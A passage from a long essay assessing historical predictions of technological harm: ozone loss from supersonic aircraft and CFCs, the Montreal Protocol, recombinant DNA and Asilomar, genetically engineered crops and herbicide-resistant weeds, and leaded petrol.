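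Douglass, Carroll and colleagues (1991), in a companion NASA report, found that three independent groups of modellers all predicted a significant ozone loss for aircraft flying at about 20 kilometres. Their agreement is some evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because all three models left out the same chemistry on cloud particles. The warning is more credible because the fleet Johnston analysed would have put about as much nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere each year as natural processes do.

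The accuracy of these estimates can't be checked because the fleet never flew. Airlines ended up with a handful of Anglo-French Concordes, and the 13 still flying in 1990 were too few to affect the world's ozone. The prediction therefore belongs under "unknown" rather than "false alarm". It can't be credited with averting the harm either, because Congress had cancelled the project before Johnston published.

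### The estimates for CFCs

Manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930 as safe replacements for poisonous or flammable refrigerants. CFCs avoid both dangers because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they do not break down in the lower atmosphere, and they gradually drift up to the stratosphere. For over forty years, nobody predicted that this would do any harm.

In 1973 researchers working on the aircraft problem found that chlorine could destroy ozone much as nitrogen oxides do. The next year Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, showed that CFCs might be a large source of chlorine, because ultraviolet light in the stratosphere would split the molecules and release it. Later measurements of chlorine compounds at different heights confirmed this. The aircraft assessment that Congress had ordered therefore helped to reveal a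 more serious threat than the aircraft themselves.

According to *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (Los Angeles Times, February 1986), the original warning was that 20 to 30 per cent of the ozone layer would eventually be lost. The National Research Council, which organises studies for the National Academy of Sciences, then produced a series of estimates. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports the first two, which assume that the world would keep using CFCs and similar gases.

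| Year | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

By 1979, largely because of the same measurement, the predicted danger from the aircraft had disappeared and the predicted danger from CFCs had doubled. The CFC estimate rose because much of the chlorine in the stratosphere is bound up in hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone. Hydroxyl frees this chlorine, so more hydroxyl meant more active chlorine.

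Around that time, a British government report concluded that scientists understood ozone loss too poorly for such estimates to mean much. The later figures supported that view about the size of the loss, but it would have been wrong to doubt the danger itself, because none of the revisions removed the basic mechanism. The 1976 panel handled the uncertainty fairly well by giving a range of 2 to 20 per cent, which included both later estimates.

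As with the aircraft, the predicted change in total ozone from CFCs was the difference between losses at some altitudes and gains at others. In one calculation, Donald Wuebbles of the Livermore laboratory found a total loss of 2 per cent, the net result of a 30 per cent loss in the upper stratosphere and a 10 per cent gain lower down, where there is more ozone. Even if the total had been right, it would have hidden a large change in the atmosphere.

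The low estimates also depended on assumptions about future CFC use. Most modellers assumed that emissions would stay constant, but Wuebbles told the Los Angeles Times that production had grown by about 10 per cent in each of the previous three years. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency allowed for growth and predicted an ozone loss of 26 per cent by 2075 if production grew by 2.5 per cent a year, and of as much as 60 per cent by the middle of the 21st century if it grew by 4.5 per cent. The assumed growth rate evidently affected the predictions at least as much as the chemistry did, although many scientists thought the agency's figures too high.

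The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. As estimates of ozone loss fell, pressure for further restrictions faded, and Rowland complained that the industry "jumped all over those low numbers" to justify continued production. By 1984 many people thought the issue was over.

### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. (A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level.) Scientists now define the ozone hole as the area with less than 220 units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*).

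An American satellite had been recording the same decline. Donald Heath, who ran the instrument, said his team at first suspected a fault because the values were so low. By October 1985 ozone over the South Pole was about 45 per cent below the level elsewhere in the world. Nearly all the models implied that CFCs should have destroyed about half of one per cent of the world's ozone by then, too little to detect. Rowland told the paper, "We were promised an early warning, but we didn't expect 45%," and said that none of the models in use showed the Antarctic loss.

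Modellers had missed the hole because they calculated only reactions between gases. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere sits in two compounds that leave ozone alone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. As gases they barely react with each other. Over Antarctica they react on the surface of cloud particles:

1. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, cuts off the air over Antarctica. In the darkness the air cools to below about −78°C, and thin clouds of water and nitric acid form in the stratosphere.
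2. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate meet on the cloud particles and react to form chlorine gas. The reaction also produces nitric acid, which stays in the particles. This removes the nitrogen oxides that would otherwise bind the chlorine again.
3. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas into single atoms, which attack ozone and become chlorine monoxide.
4. The usual cycle would now need free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at this height. Instead, two molecules of chlorine monoxide join together, and sunlight breaks up the pair and releases the chlorine. Destruction can then continue for weeks, until most of the ozone between about 12 and 20 kilometres has gone.

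In early 1986 Rowland guessed roughly how the ozone hole formed. He suggested that reactions in the long winter darkness built up molecules that sunlight then broke apart. In 1987 an expedition flew instruments into the hole and confirmed that chlorine and cloud particles were responsible.

CIAP's scientists came fairly close to the missing chemistry. According to Douglass and colleagues, in the early 1970s they considered reactions on particles in the stratosphere but not the clouds that form near the poles. The omission was understandable, since the flight routes and the people at risk were mostly at middle latitudes, but it meant that the scientists did not examine the region where the worst damage occurred.

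The ozone hole is therefore a missed harm, even though Molina and Rowland had correctly warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. The 1984 estimate was of a small loss, spread over the globe, some time in the next century. Scientists had refined that estimate for ten years by measuring known reactions more accurately, but this work could not have revealed that a whole class of reactions was missing.

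The discovery also reopened the question of how much aircraft would damage the ozone layer. Nitrogen oxides destroy ozone but also bind chlorine, and extra nitric acid might produce more cloud. Johnston and colleagues wrote that there were no firm grounds for predicting even whether cloud chemistry would increase or reduce the damage from aircraft. In the 1990s researchers found that tiny sulphate particles throughout the lower stratosphere also turn nitrogen oxides into nitric acid, which again reduced the calculated effect of aircraft.

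### The Montreal Protocol

Forty-three countries met in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the British paper was published. The United States hoped for an immediate ban on CFCs in spray cans, but the countries agreed only to study the problem and meet again in 1987.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol at that next round, on 16 September 1987. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and halve it by the end of the century. Scientists were still flying through the ozone hole that month and had not yet published their explanation, so governments acted before anyone had settled the cause. Johnston and colleagues attribute the agreement to both the moderate predicted losses and the unexplained hole. The 1984 estimates alone had not been enough to produce a treaty.

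The first version of the Montreal Protocol would not have stopped chlorine from rising in the stratosphere. Countries tightened the rules repeatedly as the evidence improved, and industrial countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. Every country has since ratified the treaty. The treaty seems a good example of what Collingridge recommended, a decision that people can correct as they learn more, although here the corrections all made it stricter.

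### A world without the treaty

Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues estimated in 2009 what would have happened without any controls. They used a model that combined chemistry, sunlight and winds, and assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Severe polar losses lasted all year instead of only in spring. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere also collapsed in the 2050s, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled at northern middle latitudes in summer.

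The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1982 that each 1 per cent loss of ozone would eventually cause 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. If that ratio held, a 17 per cent loss would cause roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases a year. This would have been a very large harm, even though most skin cancers are curable and people might have spent less time in the sun.

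Newman and his colleagues' figures for the 2060s deserve less weight than their figure for 2020. A growth rate of 3 per cent was modest by the standards of the early 1980s, but governments would very probably have acted before two thirds of the ozone layer disappeared. It is more realistic to assume that they would have acted ten or twenty years later than they did. The damage would then have been smaller than in the model but still serious, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

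The case for calling this an averted harm is nonetheless unusually strong, because few other averted harms have such good evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Scientists have measured the chemistry in the model inside a real ozone hole, and concentrations of the chemicals rose while people produced them and fell after they stopped.

### Recovery so far

Ozone-destroying chemicals peaked around 2000. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that in the Antarctic stratosphere they have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to current policies. The main report of the next assessment,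 the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, is due at the end of 2026.

Weather makes the recovery hard to see from one year to the next. The ozone hole of 2025 was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and says that long-term recovery is still on track. Newman estimates that the hole could have been another 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level. That comparison understates what the treaty achieved, because without it the level would have kept rising after 2000.

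The recovery dates are predictions and may prove too early. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and leaks of chemical feedstocks could delay recovery by up to a decade. These feedstocks are ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, such as plastics. The Montreal Protocol exempts them because its negotiators expected very little to escape.

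## Recombinant DNA and genetically engineered crops

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including some of their own. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, and worried that the resulting microbes might spread disease. Nobody was selling a product of the technique yet, so this was the stage at which Collingridge thought a technology was easy to change but people knew too little to justify changing it. Farmers began growing crops made with the technique in the 1990s, which prompted a second set of predictions, about food, yields, butterflies and weeds.

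### The hazards in the Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, describes a tense telephone call in which the biologist Robert Pollack asked him why. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether SV40 could cause cancer in people. Berg at first dismissed the objection but abandoned the experiment a few months later. By 1973 other Californian scientists had made the technique much simpler. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some researchers who then asked for materials planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

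*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) named three main hazards. All involve plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another.

- **Tumour genes.** Bacteria carrying DNA from animal viruses might spread among people and increase the incidence of cancer.
- **Drug resistance and toxins.** New plasmids might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make poisons, that those bacteria did not have before.
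- **Hidden viruses.** Animal DNA contains sequences in common with some tumour viruses, so a scientist who copied random pieces of it in bacteria might copy something dangerous by accident.

The signatories asked scientists to defer the first two kinds of experiment and to think carefully before doing the third. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They gave no probabilities, and probably had too little data to estimate any.

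### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most work resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk. It sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with precautions ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out.

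They also recommended biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, who attended the conference, later built such a strain of *E. coli*. It could not make its cell wall without a chemical that is scarce in the human gut, and bile salts killed it.

Berg and colleagues thought some experiments were too dangerous even with these precautions. They wanted scientists to keep deferring work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. They expected to revise these recommendations, and wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, only four or five people voted against the statement. One was James Watson, who had helped discover the structure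 of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the affected research in the United States, turned the statement into detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. According to Time, the guidelines required safeguards ranging from ordinary precautions (P1) to ultra-secure laboratories (P4) for work with animal tumour viruses or primate cells, and kept the ban on the most dangerous experiments.

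Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had lacked advice from experts on infection, who knew better how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. The NIH had also included no procedure for changing the rules, so they stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years.

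### Experiments on the feared hazards

To spread tumour genes, bacteria would first have to survive in someone's gut or pass the genes to other bacteria that could. The viral DNA would then have to get out of the bacteria and into human cells, and cause disease there. Researchers tested most of these steps with K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in nearly all the experiments.

In 1975 two British bacteriologists who had been at Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson and H. Williams Smith, published tests in which people swallowed large doses of K-12. The bacteria disappeared within days and rarely passed plasmids to the bacteria already living in the gut. Other researchers tried to make K-12 dangerous by giving it genes that help other strains cause disease. Experts reviewed this work at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported that nobody had produced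 a fully pathogenic strain.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested the tumour hazard directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters, and put its DNA into K-12. If mice caught polyoma from the bacteria, their blood would contain antibodies to it. The team worked in a P4 laboratory. Opponents sued to stop the study, but a federal court ruled against them in March 1978.

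The team published its results in *Science* in 1979. Mice that swallowed or were injected with live bacteria carrying one copy of the polyoma DNA did not become infected. But some mice did become infected when the team injected them with bacterial viruses carrying two copies of the DNA joined end to end. The bacterial viruses were far less infectious than polyoma itself. Some preparations of the DNA also caused tumours in hamsters.

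Critics thought the NIH had designed the study to reassure people. Grist cites the historian Susan Wright's account of a planning meeting, where one scientist argued that using known pathogens would be better science but worse politics. Another called the subject "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The article also says that no major journal published the tumour results, but *Science* published the team's hamster paper. Wright's point about the choice of bacteria is stronger, because testing a feeble strain provides little evidence about hardier ones, although it was a fair test of the experiments most scientists were doing.

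The NIH first relaxed its rules in January 1979, before the polyoma papers came out, so it cannot have based the change on the published papers. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that by early 1978 Berg had counted more than 250 studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. In January 1980 the NIH put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern. The Distillations article also says that the guidelines became voluntary in 1981, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) says that institutions with NIH funding have always had to comply.

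### Small all along, or small because of the precautions

Some biologists argued before the results came in that the danger had never been large. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, from 1977, points out that only a tiny fraction of bacterial species can cause disease, and that they need several distinct abilities to do it. The bacteria already in the gut are also hard to displace. Early in the 20th century, Élie Metchnikoff tried and failed to displace them with yogurt, hoping to prolong life.

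Defenders of the precautions reply that in 1974 nobody had shown that this reasoning applied to the new microbes. Those 250 studies are also weak evidence that the work would have been safe without precautions, because scientists did most of them under restrictions.

The years after 1980 are better evidence. By then the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, nearly all at the lowest level of concern, and the feared epidemics still did not occur. Precautions that scientists had stopped taking can't explain that outcome. For ordinary work with K-12, the fears of 1974 therefore count as a false alarm. The tests gave regulators a good reason to believe the danger was small several years before long experience could have.

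This verdict does not cover the experiments that stayed under strict control, such as those with genes from the most dangerous microbes. Their risk in 1974 is best described as unknown, and experience with weakened laboratory bacteria is a poor basis for judging the risk of engineered pathogens.

Fredrickson argues against judging Asilomar by the later absence of harm or the later benefits. That is a good rule for judging whether the biologists acted sensibly on what they knew, but assessing the accuracy of their prediction requires the later evidence.

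### Biological weapons and other omissions

Asilomar's organisers deliberately excluded the technique's use in weapons from the discussion. David Baltimore, an organiser, told the participants that it was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but that "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question". A working group on plasmids had written that military uses were perhaps the greatest hazard and wanted a treaty to prohibit them. As Cobb recounts, the organisers kept this out of the statement. Berg proposed a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available, and the meeting accepted it.

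The omission was serious, because the Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. Soviet scientists continued this work even though the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the conference, prohibited it. A statement from Asilomar probably would not have stopped them. But an account of the conference as successful foresight is incomplete if it omits that the organisers set aside what some participants considered the largest risk.

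The scientists at the meeting also set aside the ethics of altering human genes. GMWatch (2025), a campaign group critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the meeting focused "on the means, not the ends". The public had no say. Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers invited, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, because that was a decision for society.

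### Verdicts after fifty years

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference, and this time biological weapons were on the agenda. According to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), the historian Luis Campos, one of the meeting's organisers, said people remember the 1975 conference in three competing ways, as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of research, or as an elite's self-serving attempt to avoid regulation.

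Participants in the 1975 conference have mostly defended it. Baltimore told Distillations that "things would have been a lot worse" without it. Watson disagreed, calling the affair "hopelessly overblown" in 1977. Imperiale and Casadevall come close to accepting both views, calling the fears "greatly overstated" and the outcome "a remarkable success story". Imperiale also thinks it would be hard to repeat. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), he says that very few people could do this work in 1975, while the tools are now cheap and widespread.

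Historians have paid more attention to who made the rules. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the conference's legacy lies less in specific rules than in its approach to scientific self-regulation. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, looks at the Boston area, where Cambridge held heated public hearings and then passed its own law. He concludes that local rules helped the biotechnology industry operate there. If he is right, the false alarm did less harm than Watson thought, at least in the Boston area.

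### Insulin and the other promises

Scientists at Asilomar also discussed benefits, especially insulin made by bacteria, crops that make their own nitrogen fertiliser, and gene therapy. Insulin arrived quickly. Researchers at Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre made human insulin in *E. coli* in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. Manufacturers used to extract insulin from pig and cattle pancreases, but engineered microbes now make nearly all of the world's supply.

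The benefit to patients was narrower than many people expected. A Cochrane review by Bernd Richter and Gudrun Neises compared trials of human and animal insulin and found no clinically important difference in how well they controlled blood sugar. The main gain was a reliable supply that did not depend on slaughterhouses. Insulin did not become cheap everywhere. In the United States, the list price of a vial of Humalog, a modified insulin also made by bacteria, rose from $21 in 1996 to about $275 two decades later, before its maker cut the price in 2023.

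The other promises took much longer. American regulators did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, and farmers still cannot buy wheat or maize that fixes its own nitrogen.

### Engineered crops and human health

Farmers began planting engineered crops on a large scale in 1996. Most have one or both of two traits. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt crops contain a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain insects.

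Critics predicted that food from genetically engineered crops would cause allergies, poisoning or long-term disease. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies in *Genetically Engineered Crops* and found no substantiated evidence that this food was less safe than other food. The academies also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten such food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten very little. They found no pattern in rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease or food allergy that engineered food would explain. Such a comparison would probably detect a large effect but could miss a small one.

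One allergy warning was correct, and acting on it averted harm. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. Laboratory tests showed that antibodies from people with Brazil nut allergy reacted to the new protein, which meant the soybean might have caused allergic reactions. The company abandoned it.

More recent studies have found possible harm from the herbicide rather than the food. Emmett Reynier and Edward Rubin (2025) compared American counties by how well their land suited engineered crops, and estimated that the spread of these seeds, and of the glyphosate used with them, reduced average birthweight in rural areas. Mateus Dias, Rudi Rocha and Rodrigo Soares (2023) estimated that infant mortality rose by about 5 per cent in Brazilian districts downstream from places that sprayed more glyphosate on engineered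 soybeans. Both estimates depend on statistical comparisons rather than measured exposure, so they are not conclusive, but if they are right, testing the food could not have revealed the harm.

Bt crops have had an indirect health benefit, because farmers who grow them spray less insecticide. Shahzad Kouser and Matin Qaim (2011) estimated that Bt cotton prevented several million cases of pesticide poisoning a year in India.

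### Yields

Promoters predicted that engineered crops would greatly increase harvests, while some critics predicted no increase. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) combined the results of 147 studies and found that adopting these crops raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent on average. The gains were larger for insect-resistant crops than for herbicide-tolerant ones, and larger in developing countries than in rich ones. Some of the measured gains may exist because better farmers adopted the seeds first.

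The National Academies committee agreed that Bt crops reduced losses where insects were a serious problem, but found that American yields of maize, cotton and soybeans had not risen faster after 1996 than before. These findings are compatible because insect resistance and herbicide tolerance protect the harvest without making a plant produce more in ideal conditions, and American farmers were already controlling insects and weeds fairly well with chemicals.

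Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender (2023) compared national yields across crops, countries and years, according to when engineered seeds became available. They found that the seeds raised yields, especially in poor countries. They estimated that without these crops the world would have needed 3.4 per cent more cropland to produce its 2019 harvest, and that bans on growing them had limited the worldwide gain to about a third of what was possible. The gains were therefore real but smaller than promised, partly because many governments acted on the warnings about these crops.

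### Monarch butterflies

In 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from Bt maize and fed them to monarch caterpillars. After four days 44 per cent of the caterpillars had died, while all those fed leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen had survived. The result caused widespread alarm because milkweed, the only food of monarch caterpillars, often grew in and around maize fields. The experiment showed that enough Bt pollen could kill caterpillars, but the team had not measured how much caterpillars encounter outdoors.

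In 2001, American and Canadian scientists jointly published field research on whether pollen from Bt maize harmed monarch caterpillars. Pollen from the most common types did no detectable harm at the densities they found on milkweed leaves, which the caterpillars eat. Pollen from one type, Event 176, was toxic at low densities, but farmers had planted it on less than 2 per cent of the maize area, and its makers were already withdrawing it.

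In a 2004 follow-up, Galen Dively and colleagues exposed caterpillars to pollen throughout their development, and about 24 per cent fewer survived to become adults. Only about 2.4 per cent of the breeding population would be exposed this way, so the extra deaths would come to about 0.6 per cent of that population (0.024 × 0.24). The 1999 warning was thus a false alarm about the butterfly population, although the toxic effect was real. Withdrawing Event 176 may also have averted some harm.

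While scientists were studying the pollen, farmers were killing milkweed with glyphosate. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser (2013) estimated that milkweed in the Midwest declined by 58 per cent between 1999 and 2010, and that the number of monarchs the region produced fell by 81 per cent. Researchers still disagree about how much of the monarch's decline the loss of milkweed explains. The National Academies committee did not consider the link proven, and a 2019 study of museum specimens found that both milkweed and monarchs began to decline around the middle of the 20th century. The harm to monarchs is at least a plausible example of one that assessments missed, and it would have come from herbicide-tolerant crops, not the crops that had caused the alarm.

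Assessors could have looked for this kind of effect. Between 2000 and 2002, British researchers split about 60 fields each of beet, maize and oilseed rape in half, planting one half with an engineered herbicide-tolerant variety and the other with an ordinary one. They treated each half with the weedkillers farmers would use on that variety. The engineered beet and rape had fewer weeds and butterflies than the ordinary varieties. The engineered maize had more weeds, because the herbicide farmers used on ordinary maize was so harsh.

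### Herbicide-resistant weeds

In *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance* (1997), Laura Bradshaw and three other scientists at Monsanto, which sold both glyphosate and the crops that tolerate it, wrote that they thought resistant weeds were unlikely to become a widespread problem. They gave two main reasons. Farmers had sprayed glyphosate for more than twenty years without a verified case of resistance in the field. Resistant crops had also been very hard to make, because glyphosate blocks an enzyme that plants need, and most changes that stopped it from binding to the enzyme also made the enzyme work badly. Monsanto eventually used a gene from a bacterium, and Bradshaw and her colleagues wrote that such complex manipulations were "unlikely to be duplicated in nature".

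Australian researchers had already found a glyphosate-resistant ryegrass in 1996. Ian Heap's International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database now lists about 60 species with resistant populations. Some evolved resistance in orchards or vineyards, away from engineered crops, but several of the most damaging, including Palmer amaranth in American cotton and soybean fields, evolved it where farmers sprayed glyphosate on tolerant crops year after year.

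In 2010 Todd Gaines and colleagues showed that glyphosate-resistant Palmer amaranth carried between 5 and more than 160 times as many copies of the normal gene as susceptible plants. Resistant plants produced so much of the enzyme targeted by glyphosate that the herbicide could not block it all. They had become resistant without the difficult change that Monsanto's scientists had tried to make. As with the ozone models, the experts had carefully examined the known routes but wrongly assumed that there were no others.

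The evidence from experience that Monsanto's scientists cited was also weaker than it looked. Before 1996, farmers could not spray glyphosate on a growing crop without killing it, so they mostly used it before planting or around trees. Tolerant crops let them spray it across millions of hectares during the growing season, often with no other weedkiller. Twenty years of light use without resistance problems were therefore weak evidence of what would happen under heavy use. The Israeli weed scientist Jonathan Gressel had warned in 1996 that there were fewer obstacles to resistance than people claimed. Monsanto's scientists failed to predict the harm, and farmers largely ignored the warnings of those who did.

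American regulators expected insects to evolve resistance to Bt crops, so they required farmers to plant refuges of ordinary plants nearby. Insects from the refuge mate with the rare resistant ones, and if resistance requires two copies of a gene, most of the offspring still die on the Bt crop. Bruce Tabashnik, Jeffrey Fabrick and Yves Carrière (2023) reviewed 73 cases from the first 25 years of Bt crops around the world. In 26 cases, insects had evolved enough resistance to make the crop less effective, and in 30 they had not become any less susceptible. Resistance generally came later where refuges were plentiful, so acting on the prediction delayed at least some of the predicted harm.

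## Ignored warnings and false alarms about health and environment

The harm to farmers who ignored warnings about resistant weeds was mostly financial. In the 1920s American officials set aside warnings about leaded petrol, and children in most of the world breathed its exhaust for decades. People who want governments to act early on suspected hazards often cite cases like this one. Their critics cite cases in which governments restricted something harmless. The best-known attempt to count such false alarms accepted only four of 88 alleged cases, but that number depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined.

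### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a General Motors chemist who later developed CFCs, found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engine knock. Knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early, limited how powerful and efficient an engine could be. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

Doctors already knew that lead builds up in the body. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that he expected lead dust to hang in the air near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger to the public. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

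In October 1924 five workers died after making the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at two other plants. These men had handled the concentrated compound, so their deaths did not show whether the small amount added to gasoline would harm the public.

Cumming could not ban the fuel because no law gave him authority over it, so he called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio's health department, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of public use would already have revealed any poisonings. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority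 on lead poisoning, replied that people could control conditions in a factory but not across the whole country.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, made the most accurate forecast. He predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. His speech is in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Henderson argued that many people already carried about as much lead as their bodies could tolerate, so a little more could make large numbers of them ill. He also pointed out that in one of the industry's experiments, the control animals had absorbed lead when they should have received none.

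The conference lasted less than seven hours. Ethyl had suspended sales on 5 May, and a committee of seven scientists then had about seven months to study the question. They examined 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and other workers. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled how companies distributed and used the fuel.

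The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people for a short time, and it warned that longer experience might reveal poisoning or chronic disease "of a less obvious character". It wrote that the investigation must not lapse. But the Public Health Service never did the long-term research, and according to Needleman and Gee, General Motors and Ethyl conducted and paid for all studies of the additive for the next 40 years.

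The 1926 study could hardly have detected the most important harm. The committee looked for signs of lead poisoning in working adults. Later researchers found that the main damage was to children's brains, often a loss of a few points of IQ. No doctor could see a loss that small by examining one child, so researchers had to study large groups of children to measure it.

### How the evidence changed

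Robert Kehoe, the industry's chief toxicologist, found lead in workers who did not handle the additive and in farmers in a remote Mexican village. He concluded that such amounts were natural and therefore harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people in industrial countries carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe had been comparing exposed people with other exposed people, and Henderson had made a similar complaint in 1925.

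*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the pre-industrial level of lead in blood at about 0.016 micrograms per decilitre. Between 1976 and 1980, 99.8 per cent of young American children had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre, at least 300 times as much.

In 1979 Herbert Needleman, who later co-wrote the history cited here, published a study of lead in children's milk teeth. Children with more lead in their teeth scored about five points lower on IQ tests. The lead industry attacked the study and Needleman himself, but later studies in several countries also found that lead reduced IQ, including at levels that doctors had once considered safe.

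Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which American carmakers began fitting in the 1970s to meet new pollution rules. The US Environmental Protection Agency therefore had two reasons to restrict it. From 1976 to 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Children's average blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans and household paint, which accounts for some of the decline, but the close match in timing is strong evidence that the reduction of lead in petrol caused much of it.

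*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by Michael McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or roughly 2.6 points per person. They calculated this loss from past blood lead levels and did not measure it directly.

Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, as *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* describes.

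Experts predicted the harm from leaded petrol, but the government did not act. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, blames the industry for ignoring early warnings and financing scientists willing to support it. The companies also knew of an alternative. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol with 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel for preventing knock, although alcohol was expensive. In 1925, after investing in lead, he and his employer said publicly that nothing else would work.

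### Asbestos and the European collections

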